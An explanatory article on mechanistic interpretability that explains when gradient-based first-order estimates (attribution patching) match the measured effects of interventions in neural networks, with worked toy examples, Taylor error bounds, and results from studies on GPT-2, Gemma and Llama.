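# Gradients as estimates of causal influence in neural networks: the first-order approximation and its failures

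## What does it mean to estimate an intervention's effect from a gradient?

A neural network computes its output from an input by repeatedly multiplying numbers by stored weights, adding the products, and passing the sums through a nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, and a large language model has billions of them, so nobody can tell by reading them which parts of the network produce a given behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal computations, mostly find these parts by experiment. They change one part, leave the rest alone, and see how the output changes. Gradient-based estimation uses calculus to predict that change without running the experiment.

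"What happens to the output" has to become a number first. The *metric*, M, is the single number whose change the researcher studies. It may be the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce) or the gap between the scores of two candidate answers. An *intervention* sets one part of the network to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. If the part had the value a and now has the value a + d, then d is the *displacement*, and the *measured effect* is

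M(a + d) − M(a).

Deleting a part is an intervention as well: the new value is zero and the displacement is −a.

The *gradient* of M at a, written ∇M(a), is the rate at which M changes when a starts to move. Where a is a list of numbers, the gradient holds one rate for each. Multiplying rate by distance gives the *first-order estimate*:

M(a + d) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · d,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define the two quantities in almost the same notation. To get the left-hand side, someone has to run the altered network. The right-hand side needs only the unaltered network and the displacement. The price is an assumption, that M keeps changing over the whole displacement at the rate it had at the start, and wherever M curves along the way the estimate will be off.

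### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and their weights are w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = −0.3. The hidden unit adds up the weighted inputs,

z = 0.4 × 2 + (−0.3) × 1 = 0.5,

and passes the sum through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that flattens out towards −1 and 1. Its activation is h = tanh(0.5) = 0.462. The output multiplies h by a third weight, v = 3, and the output itself will serve as the metric: M = 3 × 0.462 = 1.386.

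The chain rule gives the gradient of M with respect to w₁ by multiplying the rates of change along the path from w₁ to the output. When w₁ rises slightly, z rises twice as much, because x₁ = 2. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent at 0.5 is 1 − 0.462² ≈ 0.786, so h changes 0.786 times as much as z. M changes three times as much as h. The gradient is 3 × 0.786 × 2 ≈ 4.719, using the unrounded slope.

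Raising w₁ from 0.4 to 0.45 is a displacement of 0.05, so the estimated effect is 4.719 × 0.05 = 0.236. After the change, z = 0.6, h = 0.537 and M = 1.611, which gives a measured effect of 0.225. The estimate is about 5% too large because the S-curve is flattening over this range. Deleting w₁ is a displacement of −0.4, eight times as large. The estimated effect is −1.887 and the measured effect is −2.260, so the estimate is too small in magnitude by about a sixth.

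The calculation for w₁ began with 3 × 0.786 = 2.359, the rate at which M changes with z. Every other quantity that feeds z can reuse that number, and one sweep backwards from the output fills in a complete table:

| Quantity | Value | Gradient of M |
|---|---|---|
| output weight v | 3 | 0.462 |
| activation h | 0.462 | 3 |
| weight w₁ | 0.4 | 4.719 |
| weight w₂ | −0.3 | 2.359 |
| input x₁ | 2 | 0.944 |
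| input x₂ | 1 | −0.708 |

The estimate for h is exact for a change of any size, because the network only multiplies h by 3 to produce the output. For setting h to zero, the estimate is 3 × (−0.462) = −1.386, which equals the actual change in M.

### Weights, activations, edges and inputs

The table mixes quantities of different kinds, and an intervention means something different for each.

A model uses the same weights for every input, so changing w₁ changes the output whenever x₁ is not zero. In a language model, the same weight also acts at every position in the text. An activation is specific to one run, so h is 0.462 for the inputs 2 and 1 but different for other inputs. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses this difference in practice, with interventions on activations to locate where information takes causal effect while the model runs, and interventions on parameters to provide evidence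 about where in the model that information originates.

An edge is a connection that carries one component's output into a later component's input. Intervening on an edge changes what that later component receives, while all other components still receive the old value. In the small network, x₁ feeds only one hidden unit, so changing the edge has the same effect as changing the input. If x₁ also fed a second hidden unit, changing the input would affect both units, while changing the edge would affect only one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a component A that may influence the output C only through B, or may act on C directly while B boosts or dampens the signal. Replacing whole components cannot distinguish these arrangements, but intervening on the direct path from A to C can, because that path exists only in the second arrangement.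 The gradient estimate works the same way for edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the change in the value on an edge by the gradient of the metric with respect to that value.

In image recognition, one can intervene on the input by blacking out a patch of the picture and measuring how far the score for "dog" falls. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) expresses this effect exactly as a sum of first-order terms, one for each pixel in the patch, plus higher-order terms for single pixels and terms for pixels acting jointly. A gradient estimate keeps only the first-order terms.

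### Attention heads and the indirect-object task

Most of the experiments on language models use transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current ones. A transformer splits its input text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, at each token's position. Each layer adds to these lists through *attention heads* and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds a transformed mixture of the lists at those positions to the current one. MLPs work on each position separately, using hidden units much like h above, which are called the model's *neurons*. After the last layer, the model assigns every possible next token a score, its *logit*, and converts the logits to probabilities.

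*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on a task called indirect object identification. The model receives a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The metric is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, a gap that makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

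Wang and colleagues then traced the behaviour to a *circuit* containing 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. People had worked out this circuit in such detail that later researchers could treat it as the correct answer when testing other methods. Syed and colleagues scored automatic methods by how well they recovered it. The task is still in use. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) includes it in experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

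To test one head on this task, researchers need a value to put in place of the head's own output. They can use zero, but a value taken from a second sentence is more informative. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda pairs the *clean prompt* above with a *corrupted prompt* that differs in one word, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". The right answer is now "John". The experiment, called *activation patching*, takes three forward passes, or runs of the model from input to output. The first runs the clean prompt and stores every activation. The second runs the corrupted prompt and records the metric, still "Mary" minus "John". The third runs the corrupted prompt again, but with one head's output replaced by its stored clean value. If the metric moves back towards its clean level, that head's output carried information about which name to give. Many researchers instead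 patch corrupted values into the clean run and check whether the behaviour breaks. In the notation from the start, a is the head's output on the corrupted prompt and d is the clean output minus the corrupted one. *Attribution patching* multiplies d by the gradient instead of making the third run.

The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both of Nanda's prompts are in English, mention a store and call for a name, so components that handle any of these have nearly the same activations in both runs. Their displacements are close to zero, so both the measured effect and the estimate will be small, however much the model relies on those components in general. Heimersheim and Nanda list other corruptions of the same kind of sentence. For instance, exchanging the two names in the first clause as well changes the name that is the answer but keeps its position the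 same, which picks out components that track the name rather than its position.

### What it costs to test everything

Each intervention measures the effect of one change and needs its own forward pass. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a short sentence takes so little computing that nobody needs an estimate, but the number of passes grows quickly with finer parts and larger models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Each node is one neuron at one token position, so the count includes about 2.6 million neurons 1,024 times each. At a thousand forward passes a second, testing every node would take about a month, and the results would cover only one pair of prompts.

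Edges reach the limit sooner, since their number grows with the number of pairs of components. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, includes exact interventions on edges as a baseline. It reports results for this baseline on only two ordinary language models, GPT-2 small and a Qwen-2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The interventions took too long to run on the larger models, which have 2 and 8 billion parameters.

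The backward pass avoids this growth because, as in the small network, it reuses gradients it has already computed. Reverse-mode differentiation starts at the output and works towards the input. It computes each quantity's gradient from the gradients of the quantities that depend directly on it, so it never has to follow the same stretch of the network twice. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing all the derivatives of a single output number typically takes two to three times as much computation as the output itself, regardless of the number of inputs. In one of its timing tests, on a thermodynamics function with 50 variables, nudging each variable in turn and recomputing took 28.6 times as long as evaluating the function once, compared with 1.96 times for reverse mode. Reverse mode needs more memory, though, because the computer must keep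 the forward pass's intermediate values until the backward pass has used them.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes, which supply every displacement, and one backward pass, which supplies every gradient. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, has 1,200 heads, so testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much compute. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible experimenter would test each head at all positions together and then test individual positions only for the heads that matter. Even so, such shortcuts don't make it practical to test billions of neurons.

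### Why a missed component is worse than a false alarm

Few researchers take such estimates as final. Kramár and colleagues use them to decide what to test. They rank all nodes by the absolute value of the estimate, then carry out the real intervention on the top nodes in order. Zhang, Zheng and Wang treat the same procedure as the main baseline to beat.

Under this procedure, false negatives are much more serious than false positives. An unimportant neuron with a large estimate (a false positive) wastes one forward pass, and the measured effect then reveals the mistake. An important neuron with a small estimate (a false negative) may rank forty millionth, where no one will ever test it, and measuring the neurons at the top of the list won't reveal that it is missing. Finding it would mean testing the rest of the list, which the estimate was supposed to make unnecessary. Nanda argues on the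 same grounds that, in a search for candidates, false negatives matter far more than false positives or general inaccuracy in the scores.

The asymmetry between false positives and false negatives depends on the second step. Syed and colleagues rank edges by their estimated effects and keep the top-ranked ones as the circuit without measuring each one, so this procedure corrects neither kind of error.

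## When is the first-order estimate accurate?

In the small network with one hidden unit, the first-order estimate was more accurate for slightly increasing w₁ than for deleting it. Taylor's theorem, which covers approximating a function from its derivatives at one point, explains both errors and gives the conditions under which they shrink.

### Deriving the error

Let t run from 0 to 1, and let g(t) = M(a + td) be the metric after the changed part has moved a fraction t of the way. The measured effect is g(1) − g(0). The slope at the start, g′(0), equals ∇M(a) · d, which is the first-order estimate. The second derivative gives the rate at which the slope changes along the way:

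g″(t) = dᵀH(a + td)d.

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of M. Its entry in row i and column j, Hᵢⱼ, is the rate at which the i-th entry of the gradient changes as the j-th entry of a changes. The product dᵀHd is the sum of Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ over all i and j. If a is a single number, dᵀHd is H × d².

Integrating twice gives the exact error:

measured effect − estimate = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dᵀH(a + td)d dt.

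The factor 1 − t appears because a change in slope at fraction t affects only the rest of the path, which is 1 − t of its length. If the Hessian H is constant along the path, the error is exactly ½dᵀHd, since 1 − t integrates to one half. Otherwise the error is ½dᵀHd, with H taken at the start, plus a remainder. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance, then at fraction t it has changed by at most Lt‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d, and the remainder is at most L‖d‖³/6 in magnitude.

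Halving the displacement halves the estimate, cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. For small displacements, the error as a share of the estimate also roughly halves, unless the estimate is zero.

The small network shows both regimes. For the rise of 0.05 in w₁, ½dᵀHd is −0.0109 and the actual error is −0.0111, so the quadratic term accounts for nearly all of it. For the deletion, a displacement of −0.4, the quadratic term is −0.698 but the actual error is only −0.373. The remainder is almost half the size of the quadratic term, so adding the quadratic term to the estimate would barely improve it.

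The argument requires the Hessian to vary smoothly. Zhang and Wang point out that the usual parts of a transformer meet this condition, because the common smooth activation functions have bounded third derivatives and normalisation layers cause problems only when their inputs have almost no variance. They also tested the cubic bound, estimating L from the Hessian at three points on each path. The bound held for 82% of the component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It must hold with the true L, so the failures presumably come from paths where the three points missed the Hessian's fastest change.

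H depends on everything between the changed part and the metric, so the shape of a neuron's own activation function predicts it poorly. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the metric's second derivatives were 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and that the two were almost uncorrelated.

### An example in which the sign flips

Suppose M(a) = 2a + 3a² and a changes from 0 to d. The gradient at 0 is 2, so the first-order estimate of the change in M is 2d. This omits the second-order term, 3d². There are no higher-order terms, because the Hessian is 6 everywhere.

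| Displacement d | Estimate 2d | Omitted term 3d² | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| −1/3 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| −2/3 | −1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

At d = 0.1, the estimate misses 13% of the effect. At d = −1, the estimate is −2, but the metric rises by 1. The change in the metric switches sign at d = −2/3, where the omitted term exactly cancels the estimate. For any positive d, the two terms have the same sign, so the estimate gets the direction right, but by d = 1 it accounts for less than half of the effect.

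The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the ratio of the omitted term to the estimate, here 3|d|/2. Zhang and Wang use this ratio as a score to flag estimates that may be unreliable. The ratio can't be determined from the gradient alone. For example, M(a) = 2a has the same gradient at zero, but for this function the estimate of −2 for d = −1 is correct.

### Linear functions and switching units

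The estimate is exact whenever M is linear in the changed part, as it was for the activation h in the small network. It can also be exact in networks built only from weighted sums and *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), hidden units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. As long as no ReLU's input changes sign, such a network is linear in its inputs and activations, so the estimate has no error. The same is true for the weights of any one layer. If weights in two layers change together, the changes multiply each other, which adds a quadratic term even when no ReLU's input changes sign.

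Once a unit switches, the smooth theory no longer describes the error correctly. Let M = ReLU(z) and start from z = 0.5, where the gradient is 1 and the Hessian is 0. If z is lowered by 0.4, the estimated change in M is −0.4, which is exact. If z is lowered by 2, the estimate is −2, but M falls only from 0.5 to 0, so the error is 1.5. The quadratic term is zero at the starting point, so it can't be used to predict this error. The cubic bound doesn't apply either, because the slope jumps from 1 to 0 at a single point and so no finite L exists.

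The error from crossing such a boundary equals the jump in slope times the distance travelled beyond it, here 1 × 1.5. Making the displacement slightly smaller removes the error if the path no longer crosses the boundary. Otherwise, the error shrinks only in proportion to the distance beyond it. A path through a large network may cross many boundaries, and the errors from each add up. They may cancel, or accumulate so evenly that the total looks like a smooth curve.

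The first-order estimate is rarely exact for a whole transformer, because attention multiplies activations by weights that also depend on activations, normalisation divides by a quantity that changes with its input, and many models use smoothed versions of the ReLU that curve around zero.

### Size, sign and rank order

Estimates can get the order of the effects right and their sizes wrong, or vice versa. Suppose three components have measured effects of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, and the estimates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05. Each estimate is half the measured effect, but the signs and the order are correct. If two components have measured effects of 0.50 and 0.49, and the estimates are 0.49 and 0.50, both estimates are within about 2% of the measured effects, but the order is wrong.

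The kind of accuracy needed depends on how the estimate is used. Choosing a short list of components to test requires a ranking that is roughly right near the top. Telling whether a component promotes or suppresses an answer requires the correct sign. Claiming that a head accounts for 40% of a behaviour requires an accurate size, which is the hardest of these to get from a gradient.

The first-order estimate has the right sign as long as its error is smaller in magnitude than the estimate itself, so large estimates can keep the right sign despite considerable curvature, while slight curvature can flip the sign of estimates near zero. Two components are ranked correctly if the gap between their estimates exceeds the sum of the magnitudes of their errors. An error that shrinks every estimate by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, but errors that differ between components can change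 it.

### Small and large steps along learned features

How far the linear range extends in a real model has to be measured. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured it along the features of *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent*, and its activation is how strongly its direction appears. Researchers *steer* a model by adding a multiple of one latent's direction to the residual stream.

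Guo and colleagues steered GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt, on tasks such as naming capitals, subtracting two-digit numbers and indirect object identification. They measured the effect on the log-probability of the correct answer. They first moved the activations along each latent's direction by a quarter of its standard deviation across comparable prompts. For all 380 pairs of a latent and a task, the measured effect had the estimated sign, and the median ratio of measured to estimated size was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. But steps this small typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent.

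They then added much larger displacements, one and five times the highest activation each latent reached on the evaluation prompts. They did this for two sets of latents, those that a statistical importance test had linked to the task and those with the largest coefficients in a regression of the model's output on the latent. The ranges span the four models.

| Added displacement | Latents chosen by | Error above half the estimate | Most likely first answer token changes |
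|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × maximum | importance test | 4–24% of pairs | 5–22% of cases |
| 1 × maximum | regression coefficient | 7–15% | 2–7% |
| 5 × maximum | importance test | 65–74% | 30–68% |
| 5 × maximum | regression coefficient | 39–60% | 15–34% |

At the maximum activation, the estimate is still usable for most latents. At five times the maximum, a higher activation than in any of the prompts, it fails for most latents in the first set and about half in the second.

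These results somewhat overstate the gradient's accuracy for a single step, because Guo and colleagues added the direction, then subtracted it, and compared the gradient with half the difference between the two outcomes. The quadratic term is the same for d and −d, so it cancels. In the example M(a) = 2a + 3a², steps of 1 and −1 change the metric by 5 and 1, while the gradient predicts changes of 2 and −2. Half the difference between the actual changes is still 2, which matches the gradient exactly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not assess the effect of a step in one direction only.

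They also tested one-sided changes. When they set single latents to zero, the gradient gave the right sign for 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect. When they scaled down whole sets of latents by smaller and smaller fractions, the error fell roughly with the square of the fraction in all four models, as expected from the Taylor argument.

The gradient predicted the sign of steering effects more reliably than their rank order. At one maximum activation, sign agreement was 93% or higher in every model and for both sets of latents, but the gradient identified the latent with the largest steering effect in the first set in only 16 of 28 combinations of model and task. That is still much better than chance, since Gemma-2-9B had about 46 candidates per task. The importance test used to select the latents identified the correct one in only 3 of the 28 combinations.

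### Directions that training has chosen

In a patching experiment, the two prompts determine the displacement, so the researcher can't choose to make it small. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured how accurate first-order estimates are at that scale. They used pairs of prompts with different answers and replaced only the component of the state along a single direction, at one place in the residual stream. Some directions came from simple statistics, such as the difference between the average states of two classes of sentence. Others came from *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that replacing the state along it makes the model give the other prompt's answer.

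In six models of up to a billion parameters, the median ratio of measured effect to first-order estimate ranged from 0.96 to 1.03 across models for untrained directions, and from 1.05 to 1.19 for directions trained by DAS. Tanyel and Ayvaz label this comparison exploratory, but the difference is plausible because training of this kind rewards a large measured effect, whatever its source. It therefore tends to settle on directions in which the terms that the gradient omits add to the effect. The first-order estimate can then be systematically too low for trained directions, even if its errors look like harmless noise over arbitrary ones.

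Much of the effect beyond first order comes through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 18,221 locations, and at 4,894 of them the trained direction had a larger effect than any single direction could have to first order. When they held the attention patterns fixed at those locations, 85% of the effect disappeared.

Their estimates use the gradient halfway between the two states, whereas ordinary attribution patching uses the gradient at the start. For M(a) = 2a + 3a² and d = −1, the gradient halfway is 2 + 6 × (−0.5) = −1, and multiplying by −1 gives the correct effect of +1, where the gradient at zero gave −2. In general, a midpoint gradient removes the quadratic term when the whole state is replaced and leaves an error of third order. When only the part along one direction is replaced, the state doesn't pass through that midpoint and some quadratic error remains. The method also needs a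 separate run for each location, with that location's state set halfway, so it loses the computational savings of using a single backward pass.

When whole states were replaced, the midpoint estimate was closer to the measured effect than the starting-point estimate at 79–86% of locations. It was most accurate in the first layers and near the output. In the layers between, it was typically too large, by 5–10% in the worst layers. At the last state before the output, where only a normalisation and the final weights remain, each model's median error was between 0.05% and 3.8%.

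The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which caps its logits by passing each one through 30 × tanh(logit/30). The logits that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied were typically about 42 before capping, where the curve has about a fifth of its full slope. The measured effect of the strongest single direction exceeded its first-order maximum in 47 of 71 tasks with the cap and in none without it. One curved function just before the metric can therefore spoil otherwise good estimates, and researchers can sometimes avoid this by measuring the effect before that function.

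### Flat regions around real activations

Experiments on larger movements through activation space suggest that the error in a first-order estimate does not always build up gradually with distance. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved the residual stream after the first layer in small steps from its state on one prompt to its state on another, and recorded how the output changed. The output hardly changed over most of the way, then changed abruptly within a short distance. Activation space appears to divide into *stable regions* with narrow boundaries between them, and prompts with dissimilar meanings fall into different regions.

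Networks with random weights have no stable regions. These regions form during training, and their boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models. Stable regions are much larger than the pieces on which no hidden unit switches. Moving between two prompts typically crosses one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of units switch. Most switches therefore have little effect on the output, and counting them is a poor way to predict whether a gradient estimate will be accurate.

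Gradient estimates can fail in two ways when a function has flat regions. In the middle of a flat region, the slope is close to zero, so the estimate is far too small for any displacement that ends in another region. Near a boundary, the slope is steep, so the estimate is too large for a displacement that ends in the flat region beyond. For example, the curve 1/(1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5))) rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as t goes from 0 to 1. The gradient at t = 0 gives an estimate of 0.0009 for the change over the whole interval, but the true change is almost exactly 1. The gradient at t = 0.5 gives an estimate of 2.5 for the remaining half, but the true change is 0.5. The first error is a case of *saturation*, in which a function is locally flat but a larger displacement has a large effect.

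Researchers measure how flat a region is by how far they can push an activation before later activations change by a set amount. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) pushed real and artificial activations towards random ones and recorded the step at which the state at layer 11 had moved by a set distance. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the residual stream at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the state near the end of the model had changed by more than a threshold. They call this the *plateau-breaking angle*.

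The angle depends on the direction. In six models, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared directions that separate a single concept, such as "He ran home" from "She ran home", with mixtures of two such directions. The mixtures needed a larger angle of rotation than they would if the model reacted only to the size of the displacement. In a linear network, the distance moved downstream depends on a weighted sum of squares of the displacement's components. The exponent that fitted best was close to 2 for random directions but about 2.3 for concept directions. To explain this, they propose that models store more features than they have dimensions, so features interfere with one another, and that the later layers suppress this interference while letting genuine features through.

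Flat regions do not obviously fit with the close agreement that Tanyel and Ayvaz report, including in early layers. Two differences between the experiments may explain the apparent conflict. Tanyel and Ayvaz mostly used pairs of prompts that differ in a word or two, and such prompts may lie in the same region or close to a shared boundary. They also measured the gap between two logits, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured movement of the whole late state. None of these studies tests either explanation directly.

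The dependence on direction is the more immediate problem when choosing a displacement. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the change in the model's output probabilities and found that the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least. They had to drop their plan to use one threshold for all directions, because the change never reached it in some directions and crossed it almost at once in others.

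## Which change does a gradient score describe?

The first-order estimate is a gradient multiplied by a displacement. A researcher who ranks parts of a network by their gradients alone is still choosing a displacement, the same small step for every part. Researchers studying how a network works are rarely interested in that change.

### Sensitivity and removal

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between slightly changing an input and removing it with an example of two investments. The capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ = $100,000 and x₂ = $1,000 are the amounts invested. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much to the final capital as an extra dollar in the first. But the first investment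 supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000, so removing it would reduce the capital by over ten times as much as removing the second.

The function is linear, so neither calculation has approximation error. The two rankings differ because the first comparison changes each investment by one dollar, while the second changes each investment by its full amount. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls what the gradient measures *sensitivity* and distinguishes it from an input's actual effect on a prediction.

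The same happens in the small network from the first section. The gradient is 2.359 for w₂ and 0.462 for v, so a small step in w₂ moves the output about five times as far as an equal step in v. But deleting v removes the entire output of 1.386, while deleting w₂ changes it by only 0.606, because deletion moves v from 3 to 0 and w₂ only from −0.3 to 0.

Sensitivity is the right quantity for some purposes, such as finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier fail, which depends on where small steps have the largest effect. But someone looking for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour usually wants to know what happens without them.

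### The same function with different gradients

Comparing equal steps also assumes that a step of 0.01 means the same thing for every weight. In many networks it doesn't. Take one hidden ReLU with an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight v:

y = v · relu(wx).

For any positive number c, relu(cz) = c · relu(z). Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 therefore gives

(v/10) · relu(10wx) = (v/10) · 10 · relu(wx) = y

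for every input x. When wx is positive, y = vwx, so the gradient of y is vx for w and wx for v. With x = 1, w = 2 and v = 3, the two versions compare as follows.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| w | 2 | 20 |
| v | 3 | 0.3 |
| output y | 6 | 6 |
| gradient for w | 3 | 0.3 |
| gradient for v | 2 | 20 |
| w × its gradient | 6 | 6 |
| v × its gradient | 6 | 6 |

Ranking by gradient puts w first in the original network and v first in the rescaled one, although the two networks compute the same function. Ranking by weight size does the reverse, putting v first in the original and w first in the rescaled network. Of the three scores, only the product of weight and gradient is the same in both networks.

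This holds for any metric M that depends on y. In terms of the new weights, the metric is M(w′/10, 10v′), so by the chain rule its gradient with respect to w′ is a tenth of its gradient with respect to w. Deleting the weight now moves it ten times as far, so the first-order estimate doesn't change. The error from curvature is also unchanged, because the second derivative shrinks by a factor of 100 while the squared displacement grows by the same factor.

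The two products in the table are also equal, since deleting either weight removes the unit's effect. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves more generally that the sum of weight times gradient over a ReLU unit's incoming weights (including the bias) equals the sum over its outgoing weights.

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) showed in *Path-SGD* that rescaling affects training too. They rescaled many of the hidden units in randomly initialised networks for recognising handwritten digits, without changing the functions the networks computed. Gradient descent then did far worse than from the original weights.

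The freedom to rescale extends beyond ReLUs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists it for every activation function whose output scales when its input is scaled. The hyperbolic tangent allows only a change of sign, so the first section's network can't be rescaled this way. Attention heads allow more freedom. A head computes its attention weights from products of *queries* and *keys*, two sets of numbers derived from the residual stream, and any invertible matrix applied to the queries can be undone in the keys. If the matrix mixes several query dimensions, deleting one query weight produces a different function than it would have before. For such weights, even weight times gradient depends on the coordinates that training happened to give the head.

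Scores that change when units are rescaled can fail badly. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, multiplied the activations of ReLU units by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and adjusted the outgoing weights so that the network still computed the same function. A pruning method that keeps the units with the most variable activations then chose almost unrelated sets of units in these equivalent networks. The overlap (units in both sets divided by units in either) was 0.35, and random choice gives about a third. When Asiaee multiplied the variance by the squared length of the unit's outgoing weights, which cancels the scaling factor, the overlap was 1.

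Raw weight gradients still support some comparisons. In a fixed network, one weight's gradient can be compared across prompts because its scale stays the same. Rescaling also preserves the gradient's sign and the order of gradients among one unit's incoming weights, since those gradients all shrink or grow together. Raw gradients also correctly predict the effect of equal absolute changes, such as adding 0.001 to one weight or another. They can't establish that a weight matters more than one in another unit or layer, or that it matters more in one model than in another. Raw second derivatives don't help, since *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same rescaling can make the loss around a trained ReLU network arbitrarily sharp.

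### What to put in place of the removed part

Multiplying the gradient by a displacement solves the problem of scale, but the researcher has to choose the displacement. If an intervention changes an activation from a to c, the estimated change in M is ∇M(a) · (c − a). Suppose a is 10 on the current prompt and the gradient there is 0.5. The activation averages 9.8 over many prompts and is 7 on a second prompt.

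| Replacement | Displacement | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| zero | −10 | −5 |
| average | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| value on the second prompt | −3 | −1.5 |

One gradient gives three estimates that differ by up to a factor of 50, and all three could be accurate because each describes a different change. Setting the activation to zero removes everything the component contributes. Setting it to the average keeps the constant part and removes only what distinguishes this prompt from a typical one. Setting it to its value from the second prompt removes only what distinguishes the two prompts.

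Let g be the gradient, which also varies from prompt to prompt. Averaged over prompts, the estimated effect is −avg(g·a) for replacing the component's output a with zero, and −avg(g·a) + avg(g)·avg(a) for replacing it with its mean. The second expression is minus the covariance of g and a. The two estimates differ by avg(g)·avg(a), the part attributed to the component's average output. A component that always outputs the same value therefore has a mean-replacement effect of exactly zero, however much the later layers rely on that value.

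Zero is also a weak baseline because its meaning depends on where the scale starts. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two image networks that compute the same function, except that one receives its inputs shifted by a constant and cancels the shift internally. The networks have the same gradients, but gradient times input produces different saliency maps for them. A displacement between two values from real inputs avoids this problem because the subtraction cancels the shift. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is also arbitrary inside a language model, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state for a component's output.

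For weights, the choice between zero and the mean may matter less. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights in a one-billion-parameter Gemma model with either zero or the mean of their matrix. Both replacements caused nearly the same damage because the means were tiny compared with the weights they replaced.

The choice of replacement value for an activation changes the results even when researchers run every intervention exactly. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measured the importance of attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They compared each method's ranking with the ranking they got by using values from a prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero, 0.83 for both the mean and a value from a random prompt, and 0.91 for a constant trained to do as little damage as possible.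 For the median component, this constant caused 11% of the damage that zero caused and a third of the damage that the mean caused.

Li and Janson attribute the excess damage to *spoofing*. Replacing a component's output deletes information, but the replacement may also insert false information or put later layers in a state that did not occur in training. Replacing the output with the trained constant deletes as much information about the prompt as replacing it with zero, so any extra damage from zero must come from what zero inserts.

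Using zero as the replacement value can also make a circuit look better. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and replaced everything else in the model. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% when the replacements were values from other inputs. Zeroing the rest of the model removes the components that suppress the predicted token, so the circuit's score can rise for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

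### A complete check in a fly-vision network

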